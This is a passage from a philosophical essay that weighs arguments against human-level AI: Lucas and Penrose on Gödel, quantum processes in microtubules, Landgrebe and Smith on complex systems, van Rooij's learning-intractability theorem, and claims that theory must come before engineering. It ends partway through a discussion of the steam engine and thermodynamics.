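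A machine could have exactly the weakness Lucas describes and still count as human-level AI. Lucas is arguing that minds and machines are not the same, which one difference would be enough to show. He expects people to build machines that outdo human minds in many respects, and he calls the question they cannot answer "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". The average person has never heard of a Gödel sentence, and human-level AI only has to match that person across a range of intellectual tasks.

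*The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains that Gödel thought his incompleteness theorem showed that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any Turing machine or there are arithmetical truths that nobody can ever prove. He believed human thought was superior but did not claim to have proved it. Lucas, and later Penrose, went further and claimed that the mind cannot be a machine.

### Nobody can verify their own consistency

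The standard objection is to the third step. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove this too. To assert the sentence itself, a mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to model the mathematician's own mind, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent.

Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot be used to prove its own consistency. So if mathematicians are machines, they can't prove that they are consistent, and therefore can't use Lucas's argument to prove anything that the machine modeling them can't. Assuming that they can prove their own consistency means assuming that they are not machines, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

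Lucas replies that people can argue informally for their own consistency, and that they have to assume it to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* answers that someone might have to assume they were consistent and still be wrong. Mathematicians can sometimes establish a system's consistency using assumptions from outside it, but it is not clear how anyone could step outside their own mind to do the same. Lucas himself notes that naive set theory was deeply embedded in common sense and still turned out to be inconsistent.

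The philosopher C.H. Whiteley made the same point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

### Human mathematicians make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, because anyone can prove any statement from a contradiction. If a person's beliefs about arithmetic contain a contradiction, the theorem doesn't apply to them, and it wouldn't apply to a machine that copied them either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines.

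Lucas thinks human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People drop a contradiction when they notice it, and they don't believe everything that follows from it, such as that they live on Mars. He concludes that a person resembles a fallible machine that corrects itself, and that Gödel's theorem would still apply to such a machine.

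That is a reasonable description of people, but Lucas's argument still fails. To use the theorem against a self-correcting machine, he would need to know that its corrections eventually remove every error. No one knows that about such a machine, or about mathematicians. In 1947, before Lucas wrote, Turing told the London Mathematical Society that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. He thought it unfair to demand perfection from machines when people guess and get things wrong.

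*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) argues that Lucas and Penrose misdescribe mathematics. Mathematicians choose their assumptions as well as derive results from them. The choice is fallible and follows no exact method, and nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents a machine from making such choices. AI systems that prove new theorems already work partly by making guesses and then checking them. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) similarly attributes the whole argument to misinterpretations of the theorem.

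The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different objection in 1967. He pointed out that constructing a formal system's Gödel sentence requires a thorough understanding of the system, and any system that described a human mind would probably be far too complicated for anyone to understand that well. So the most Lucas could show is that people are either not machines or machines that can't understand their own programs. Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help. Perhaps they could, but even if people are machines that can't understand their own programs, that wouldn't stop engineers from building one, since they already train neural networks without understanding how they work.

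### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He rejects the idea that mathematicians blindly follow an unfathomably complex algorithm. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he holds that mathematicians really are doing what they think they are doing, so the procedures available to them "ought all to be knowable".

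Introspection seems to reveal less about how the brain works than this argument requires. People recognise faces and produce grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules their brains use, and mathematicians often can't explain where an idea came from. They can check each step of a finished proof, but a computer can do that too.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers found more interesting when he reviewed the book in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). It goes roughly like this:

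1. A mathematician knows that their own reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths.
2. Suppose the mathematician is a particular machine, F.
3. Then everything that follows from F's reasoning together with the statement "I am F" must also be true.
4. So the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true.
5. But the mathematician has just worked this out from the supposition that they are F, so the enlarged system does prove its own Gödel sentence. Gödel showed that no consistent system can.
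6. So the mathematician is not F, and the same goes for any other machine.

This version avoids some of the objections to Lucas, because the mathematician doesn't have to establish separately that F is consistent. Chalmers thinks the fault lies in the first step, which assumes that someone knows their own reasoning to be sound. He argues that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the person is a machine. If he is right, the argument shows that nobody has this knowledge.

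In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), the physicist Mir Faizal and three colleagues use Gödel's theorem to argue that no algorithm can capture all of reality. They expect a final theory of physics to be a set of axioms from which physicists could calculate space and time. Gödel's theorem implies that some truths could not be proved from those axioms. They conclude that only non-algorithmic understanding can reach those truths, and that the universe therefore can't be a computer simulation.

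The conclusion doesn't follow, because a computer can simulate a system even when some questions about the system are uncomputable. For example, a child could work through a Turing machine's steps one at a time, but no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this distinction when discussing a proof by the physicist Toby Cubitt and colleagues. They showed that no algorithm can decide, for every model material of a certain artificial kind, whether it has an important energy property. That does not show that any of those materials would be impossible to simulate. Similarly, a computer could reproduce what a brain does this afternoon even if some questions about what the brain would do over an infinite future were uncomputable.

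### Quantum processes in the brain

In *Emperor's new mind*, Penrose (1990) holds that mental states depend on the same physical laws as inanimate objects. If human thought is uncomputable, some of those laws must be uncomputable too. Standard quantum mechanics does not provide such laws, since a quantum computer can compute only the functions a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore needs new physics and a place for it in the brain.

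Penrose looks for the new physics in the collapse of quantum states. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, but people observe only one of them. He proposes that gravity makes the superposition collapse, even without a measurement, after about *ħ/E*, where *ħ* is a constant of quantum physics (about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and *E* is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the arrangements of mass in the two states. Under this proposal, an electron could stay in superposition almost indefinitely, while a cat's superposition would collapse almost immediately. Penrose suggests that the outcome of the collapse is uncomputable, rather than random as in standard quantum mechanics.

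The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help give neurons and other cells their shape. In the theory he developed with Penrose, the proteins in many microtubules enter a shared superposition, and its collapse produces a moment of conscious experience, perhaps forty times a second. Each superposition would have to last about 25 thousandths of a second.

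Most physicists doubt that a quantum superposition could last long enough in a warm, wet brain to affect thought. When something in superposition interacts with its surroundings, the superposition spreads into them and stops having noticeable effects, a process called decoherence. This is why engineers keep many quantum computers close to absolute zero. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that collisions with ions and water molecules, and the electrical pull of nearby ions, would destroy superpositions in neurons and microtubules within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. The neural processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

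Hameroff and two colleagues, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski, replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed his own model instead of theirs, assuming a much wider separation between the superposed states than their theory requires. With this and other corrections, his method gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is much longer than Tegmark's result but still 250 to 2,500 times too short. They suggested several ways to make up the difference, including a protective layer of charged particles around the microtubules and energy from the cell's metabolism, which could sustain the quantum state as a power supply sustains a laser beam.

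Tegmark's figures therefore don't settle the question, but the reply relies on protective mechanisms without showing that they work in a living brain. A bigger problem for the theory is that long-lived superpositions would show at most that the brain is a quantum computer, which still could not do anything uncomputable. Penrose also needs superpositions to collapse in the way he describes, the outcome to be uncomputable, and neurons to use it when someone thinks about mathematics. His main reason for believing all this is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so the theory has little support if that argument fails.

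Forecasts would still have to change if the brain were an ordinary quantum computer. A classical computer might need impossibly large resources to emulate it, and the dates that Sandberg and Bostrom calculated from the price of computing power would be far too early. Engineers would instead need large quantum computers, which many companies are already trying to build.

### A machine that is not a computer

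Even if Penrose is right that the brain does something uncomputable, Chalmers's reply still applies. Engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same physical process, whether or not the device counts as a computer.

Chalmers develops the point in his reply to Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher who argued that human minds are more powerful than any Turing machine and that AI is not. Chalmers sees little reason to believe the first claim, because he thinks the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail. If it is true, he sees little reason to believe the second, because whatever gives people this power should also be available to engineers. Bringsjord also argued that a Turing-level machine could never create anything above its own level. Chalmers replies that this is true only of a machine limited to its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. An ordinary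 computer that could observe and manipulate the physical world might direct the assembly of a device that used uncomputable processes, just as a factory robot can help build a car without being able to drive.

Chalmers also objects to measuring intelligence by what a system can compute in principle. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein might all be limited to what a Turing machine can compute, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. A machine could therefore be far more capable than any human while staying within the same limit.

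Lucas made a similar concession in 1961. He allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might stop being predictable from its parts and begin to have a mind of its own. He would refuse to call such a system a machine, and would say that people had found a second way, besides having children, to bring minds into the world. For anyone who judges human-level AI by what it does, this is only a disagreement about what to call the system.

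The reply works even better against Dreyfus. He thought the brain might use processes below the level of symbols and rules, but such processes can be computable. In a neural network, for example, no single unit stands for a word or an idea, yet most current AI consists of such networks, which ordinary chips run by doing a great deal of arithmetic. According to *Computation in Physical Systems*, networks with a finite number of units, of the kinds that have any foreseeable practical use, compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. Theorists have defined more powerful networks, but their connection strengths would have to be uncomputable numbers, exact to infinitely many decimal places. Dreyfus may have been right about how people think, but that would be a reason for engineers to write different programs rather than build a different kind of computer.

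Chalmers's reply to Penrose defends the claim that human-level AI is possible better than the claim that it is achievable within a few centuries. Nobody has written down the uncomputable law that Penrose is looking for, so nobody can estimate how long it would take to find it and build a device that uses it. Engineers might not need to understand the law if they could grow brain tissue that uses it, or if machines could match human performance without it. Otherwise, the few-centuries claim would depend on when physicists discovered the law, which they cannot schedule.

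## Is human intelligence too complex to model or to learn from data?

If the brain does nothing uncomputable, some program could match it, but people might have no practical way to find that program. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people cannot write it because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a human being. Cognitive scientists led by Iris van Rooij argue that producing it by training on examples of human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time. Both arguments are consistent with the mind being physical, and either, if sound, would count heavily against reaching human-level AI within a few centuries.

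### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in a paper in October 2026. They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour follows from explicit equations. In a complex system, several forces act at once, the parts keep changing one another, energy flows in and out, and the system has no fixed set of possible states. They think every organism is a complex system, and so is the natural and social world it lives in.

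Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reviews the book and reconstructs its argument. In outline:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires such a model.
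4. So human-level AI is impossible.

More computing power wouldn't help, because a faster computer would only run an inadequate model faster. Conversation is one of the book's main examples. Each remark changes the context and what the speakers are trying to do, so Landgrebe and Smith think no collection of past conversations is an adequate sample of future ones.

### A gamble that most players lose

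The argument's main technical claim is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the long-run average along one history equals the average over all possible histories. For example, one person rolling a die a million times and a million people rolling once each will both average about 3.5. Someone who watches one die for long enough therefore knows what to expect from other dice like it.

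In a non-ergodic process, these averages can differ. Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 if it lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails:

- average over all possible players: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round
- one player over many rounds: √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5% a round

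The single player does worse because wealth carries over from each round to the next. One heads and one tails multiply it by 0.9, in either order. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average result is about $13,150. But a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails finishes with 52 cents, and about 86% of players lose money. The average is high only because a few players become enormously rich.

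The gamble shows how an average can mislead, but not that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. A program that watched one player for long enough could work out the odds and the two multipliers, then predict how many players would lose money. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are less regular. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity is not enough for their argument. The gamble is easy to model because its rules never change, so they also need to show that the rules of human life change in ways no machine could learn.

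### Training data and later conditions

Machine learning does depend on the probability distribution of cases staying the same, meaning that each kind of case stays as common as it was. After training a network, engineers estimate how well it will do in future by measuring its average error on examples they held back. This works if the later cases come from the same distribution as those examples.

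Suppose a restaurant chain trained a neural network on its bookings from 2015 to 2019, leaving out some weeks to test it, and the forecasts for those weeks were wrong by only 3%. That figure would have been useless for predicting the network's accuracy in April 2020, when the restaurants had closed.

Landgrebe and Smith think that human life is always like this to some extent. Some later situations will fall outside any data that engineers collect, and good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance in those situations.

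Landgrebe and Smith use the same point against a theorem that people often cite in defence of neural networks. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with a single layer of units between its input and its output can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range, to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, it seems to follow that some network could produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't establish whether training would find that network, and that it assumes a fixed function over a fixed range of situations. They are right about both. The theorem only removes one possible obstacle, that networks might be unable to represent intelligent behaviour.

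### Do people escape the limit?

A machine without guarantees may still succeed, and people have no guarantees either. A doctor who qualified in 2010 had never seen a case of Covid-19, but she could use what she had already learned to treat patients in 2020, because lungs and oxygen worked as they always had. Most new situations are familiar in some respects, and someone who has learned the familiar part can often manage the rest.

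Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But people have had a great deal of preparation, including years of experience and a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A newborn baby has the evolved brain but not the experience, and can cope with very little.

People's ability to cope with a changing world is also a problem for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that a physical system can do this. They also say they are not claiming that its workings would be uncomputable if anyone knew them. They argue instead that nobody can obtain a model of those workings. But evolution produced the brain without a model of it, and engineers who train a network do not write down equations for what it will learn to do. To show that human-level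 AI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no search like evolution or training could produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that AI will fail on sequences of words or symbols that are absent from its training data. But AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and those proofs could not have been in the data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics, unlike a workplace, has fixed rules.

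They might have a better case with practical skills. They say that people exercise much of their intelligence unconsciously, and that no training data for it could ever exist. Few cyclists, for example, could explain how they keep their balance. But children learn to cycle without written records, by trying, falling off and trying again, and a robot could collect its own data in the same way. Rapaport similarly takes up Turing's suggestion that people might have to raise an AI from "childhood" in human society. He thinks this would need a new theory of learning, but sees no reason why such a theory could not be computable.

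### Matching a brain without modelling it

Rapaport also denies that engineers have to emulate the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which copies the steps a system takes to produce its results, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. For example, one person might work out 48 × 25 by long multiplication, and another by taking a quarter of 4,800. Both get 1,200. The few-centuries claim is only about matching human performance, so simulation in this sense would be enough.

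People vary widely in intelligence, and a human-level AI only has to fall within that range, so it wouldn't have to simulate any particular person.

Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith ask too much of a model. For example, they want self-driving cars to have a reliability that only a mathematical proof could provide, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. A model that leaves things out may even be more useful than a complete one. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, and would only be distracted by the position of every atom. People also act on incomplete models of the world, because nobody could take in everything at once.

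Landgrebe and Smith again ask for too much in their reply to Deutsch's principle about simulating physical systems. They require a model of every particle in the brain and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it could not predict what happens in an open environment.

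Being limited to one history doesn't count against human-level AI, because every person is limited to one history too. A simulated architect would be as capable as the original if she responded to the world as well as the original does, even if she couldn't predict it.

The demand to model every particle matters only if a coarser copy of the brain, such as the one in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, would not be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith think a partial copy would fail because intelligence needs the whole system to work properly. They point out that intoxication and brain diseases do serious harm even though they disrupt only some of the brain's processes. But most people can still hold a conversation after a glass of wine, which changes the chemistry of the whole brain. This suggests that human-level intelligence does not depend on getting every molecule right.

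### Impossible, or impossible with today's mathematics?

Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse the claim that no known mathematical method can model complex systems with the claim that no method ever could. They say they mean the stronger claim, and cite Turing's halting problem result as an example of this kind of impossibility. But their book contains no proof like Turing's, and most of its evidence is about the failures of existing methods. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

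The book considers whether someone might invent new mathematics for the purpose, but argues that this would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled it out. Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems cited in the book describes these systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

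The few-centuries claim is about what people will actually manage to do, so a practical obstacle that lasted a thousand years would refute it just as a logical one would. But Landgrebe and Smith give little reason to think that this obstacle would last so long. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus less than four centuries ago, so a few centuries is long enough for mathematics to change enormously. Engineers might not need new mathematics anyway, if they can train a machine to do what they cannot describe.

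### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that training cannot do this. They accept that human-level AI is possible in principle, but say they have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with something a person might do in it. She wants a program that responds to new situations in a human-like way. They make her task much easier than a real engineer's:

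- Human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.
- The examples are free of errors and bias.
- Ingenia can use any method she likes, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Her method does not have to succeed every time. It only needs a chance of success that is not negligible.
- The program counts as a success if it is slightly better than random guessing at choosing human-like responses.

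The last condition is very lenient. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses to each situation are human-like, a random guess will be human-like 1% of the time. The program only has to beat 1% by some margin. The margin can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/*nᵈ*, where *n* is the number of binary digits (bits) needed to describe a situation and *d* is a fixed number.

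The theorem states that no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof relies on a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. Someone receives examples that each consist of a string of bits and a yes-or-no answer. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to work out which. It sounds easy, but Hirahara showed that no tractable method can solve it in every case. (This assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.) The proof then goes as follows:

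1. Suppose there were a tractable method for Ingenia's task.
2. Someone could give it the examples from Hirahara's puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the answers as human behaviour.
3. If a perfect program existed, the method would, after enough attempts, find one that did better than a coin on new examples. If no short program could beat a coin, the method would not find one.
4. So anyone could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method and testing the results.
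5. Hirahara showed that this is impossible, so there is no tractable method for Ingenia's task.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". It may seem human in casual tests, but more rigorous ones will show that it goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They think building human-level AI piece by piece would not help, because combining the pieces would also be intractable.

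Waiting a few centuries would not help much either. If each extra bit in the description of a situation doubled the computation needed for learning, and computing power doubled every 2.5 years, it would double 120 times in three centuries. Engineers could then handle descriptions that were 120 bits longer, which is about fifteen letters of ordinary text.

### Hard in general, easy in particular

The problem with the proof is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the examples in Hirahara's puzzle. The proof works only if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution of examples that a fast program could generate, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. So the theorem shows that no tractable method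 can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show whether such a method can learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability problems, where the task is to find out whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions. Suppose a party's guest list must meet conditions such as "invite Anna or Ben" and "invite Carla or leave out Ben". With 300 possible guests, there are 2³⁰⁰ guest lists, far too many to check one at a time. If conditions can mention three or more guests, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

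But if each condition mentions at most two guests, the problem is easy. Leaving out Anna means inviting Ben, which means inviting Carla, and so on. The host can follow each chain of consequences to see whether it leads to a contradiction. Proving that satisfiability is hard in general would not show that this party is hard to plan. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

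The proof would also imply that computers cannot learn tasks they have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" throughout the proof would leave the mathematics unchanged, and it would seem to follow that no machine can learn to label the photographs. But a neural network learned to do so in 2012. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

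That network succeeded because its design suited photographs. It checked every part of the picture for the same small patterns, such as edges. Computer scientists call this kind of built-in assumption an inductive bias. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and most people write in grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy says nobody has proved that there is no design suited to human behaviour as a whole, though he does not claim to know that there is one.

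Defenders of the theorem could try to repair it by finding parts of human behaviour that are unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message with pen and paper using a secret random key, and no learner can predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that leaving the key out of the data makes the problem unnatural. The problem also has little to do with human-level AI, which would need to be able to encrypt messages but not to guess other people's keys.

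Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI does not meet even their very low standard. This is hard to believe for conversation. Almost no random string of 100 letters is a sensible reply to anything, whereas chatbots give sensible replies most of the time, so they do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about how quickly the task gets harder as situations get more complicated, so success with short conversations proves little about long ones. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't show how hard it would be to learn to handle situations of the size people actually face.

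Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident, unless most computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. Shulman and Bostrom call the possibility of such an accident Hard Intelligence, and because of the selection effect, we can't rule it out from the fact that humans exist.

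The argument also does not apply directly to Ingenia's task. Evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so it could have produced people easily even if her task is intractable. But the same difference means that the theorem, even if someone repaired it, would not rule out scanning a brain or simulating evolution, since neither method relies on examples of behaviour alone.

### Limits that apply to people too

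*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) uses computational complexity to argue against the idea that machines will improve themselves at an ever greater rate once they are intelligent enough. Even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows faster still, and no amount of computing power will solve the halting problem. Walsh, an AI researcher, was not arguing against human-level AI, and expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He also concedes that many complexity results concern the worst case, and that AI often finds good solutions to problems that are intractable in general.

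Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a machine does not have to solve unsolvable problems to be more intelligent than people, and that the limits on intelligence may be far above anything machines reach in practice. This reply is even stronger for human-level AI, because a machine that only has to match people doesn't need to solve problems they can't solve.

They also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that if each improvement to a machine is half as large as the one before, its intelligence will never more than double, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy replies that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no limit, although its terms also keep shrinking. That sum grows slowly, taking more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Nobody knows whether AI's improvement will resemble either series.

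The objection most relevant to the few-centuries claim is the "complexity brake", which Walsh takes from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves. Allen and Greaves argue that the more deeply scientists study a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so progress slows. This could delay a full understanding of human thought for a very long time, but it would delay human-level AI by as much only if engineers needed that understanding to build it.

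## Must science explain intelligence before engineers can build it?

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks engineers need to understand intelligence before they can build it. In *Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013), he said that "a program is a theory", written in a notation that a machine can execute, so people should ask whether it gives them insight, as they would with any other theory. He thought existing AI programs gave none, and he regarded IBM's Deep Blue and Watson, which had beaten human champions at chess and a television quiz, as little more than publicity. AI would require "a theory of being smart", he said, and "we're eons away from doing that."

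His argument seems to be:

1. A program is a theory of whatever it does.
2. So a program for human-level AI would be a theory of intelligence.
3. Scientists are eons away from a theory of intelligence.
4. So they are eons away from human-level AI.

The word "theory" has two meanings in this argument. The first step is true if a theory is any exact set of instructions, but the third step is about an explanation that scientists can understand. People can have working instructions without an explanation. For example, bakers made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

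### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky also gave a reason why scientists might never develop a theory of the mind. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve in principle, from mysteries, which will always elude them.

The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this idea in 1989. As McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, defines it, a mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to understanding that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, though electrons are no less real for that. A closed mind may even notice that something needs explaining. McGinn argues that people are in this position with consciousness:

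1. Some natural property of the brain must explain why it is conscious, because the alternative is a miracle.
2. Introspection doesn't reveal this property. People are aware of their experiences, but not of how those experiences depend on the brain.
3. Examining the brain doesn't reveal it either. The senses show how things are arranged in space, and no arrangement in space seems to explain an experience.
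4. Scientists can't infer the property from what they observe in the brain, because explaining physical observations never requires anything beyond physical concepts.
5. So people have no way of forming the concept they need.

De Léon (1995), in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem*, criticises several of McGinn's arguments. But even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his reasoning does not extend to intelligence. The fourth step of his argument relies on the principle that everything physical has a purely physical explanation. Intelligence, judged by performance, consists of physical outputs such as typed words and chess moves, so by this principle it has an ordinary physical explanation. McGinn mentions Chomsky's suggestion that the causes of behaviour might also be a mystery, but thinks consciousness is mysterious at a different level.

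Even if cognitive closure prevents people from understanding intelligence, they may still be able to build it. Engineers could run a search that finds an intelligent machine, or copy a brain, without grasping the theory behind either.

### Deutsch's missing idea

Deutsch reached a conclusion similar to Chomsky's from a very different starting point. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argues that human-level AI must be possible because computation is universal, as he had maintained since 1985. He also says the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He blames philosophy, and thinks neither computer science nor neuroscience can solve the problem without a philosophical breakthrough.

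According to Deutsch, people are special because they create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess theories and then criticise the guesses, rather than deriving theories from repeated experience. For example, Deutsch had seen thousands of dates that began with "19", but he expected the change to "20" because he understood how calendars work.

The longer version of Deutsch's essay, quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, explains why he thinks ordinary programming can't produce this ability. Programmers usually start by specifying what the output should be. But if they list the acceptable outputs of a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity affects how galaxies move, they have already made the discovery themselves. Deutsch thinks evolving a program wouldn't work either, because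 selecting the candidates that do best in a Turing test requires judges who already have the ability the program is meant to acquire.

But people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. One commenter points out that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and check them against existing data. Another replies that there are far too many hypotheses to try at random, so the difficulty is finding promising ones quickly. That difficulty is serious, but engineers can reduce it gradually without waiting for a philosophical breakthrough. Evolution is also a counterexample to Deutsch's point about judges, because it produced creative people without a creative judge, by selecting for survival and reproduction.

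Deutsch thinks human-level AI might be missing only one idea, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He argues that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed for this must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This argument is weak because, as another commenter notes, intelligence might need four components, three of which chimpanzees already have. The fourth might be small, but engineers would have to build all four.

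### Inference to the best explanation

The computer scientist Erik Larson points to a more specific gap, which is abduction, the philosophers' term for inference to the best explanation. For example, someone who comes home to a forced door, empty drawers and a missing laptop will conclude that there has been a burglary. This isn't deduction, because the evidence doesn't strictly rule out other explanations. It isn't induction, or generalising from past cases, because the person may never have had a burglary before.

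In *The End of Science?*, the final chapter of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Larson argues that machine learning is a form of induction. He says induction is provably distinct from abduction, so it cannot lead to it. He calls the kind of inference that human-level AI needs "currently not programmable" and considers deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, a dead end.

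Induction and abduction are different, but that doesn't show that an inductive training method can only produce an inductive machine. Natural selection is not a form of inference, yet it produced people who can work out that they have been burgled. Similarly, a network may learn by induction from past examples and then do something other than induction when it runs. Programmers now routinely ask language models (neural networks trained on text) why a program is crashing, and the models often find the cause. Larson could reply that the models are only adapting explanations people have already written. That may be true in some cases, but it is much harder to believe when the program is new.

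Larson is right that nobody has written down the rules of abduction. Like Chomsky and Deutsch, he assumes that somebody has to.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Machine learning researchers have had the same argument. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Ali Rahimi complained in a prize speech at NIPS 2017, a leading conference in the field, that machine learning had become "alchemy", full of tricks that worked but people barely understood. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". His examples include the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He thinks this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and only take up a complicated one once it has become useful.

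The steam engine fits this pattern well. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. His first engine kept stopping after a while. He eventually discovered that air dissolved in the water was collecting in the cylinder, and added a valve to let it out. James Watt's 1769 design, which condensed the steam in a separate vessel, roughly doubled the fuel efficiency.

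The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of steam engines in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. By then steam engines powered mines, ships and mills, but Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that "their theory is very little understood" and that people were still trying to improve them "almost by chance". Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Carnot's book with creating that science. Yet Carnot wrongly thought that heat passed through an engine without any of it turning into work.

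The theory was still worth having. Carnot wanted to know whether engines could go on improving for ever, and physicists later turned his answer into a formula:

- maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold part ÷ temperature of the hot part)

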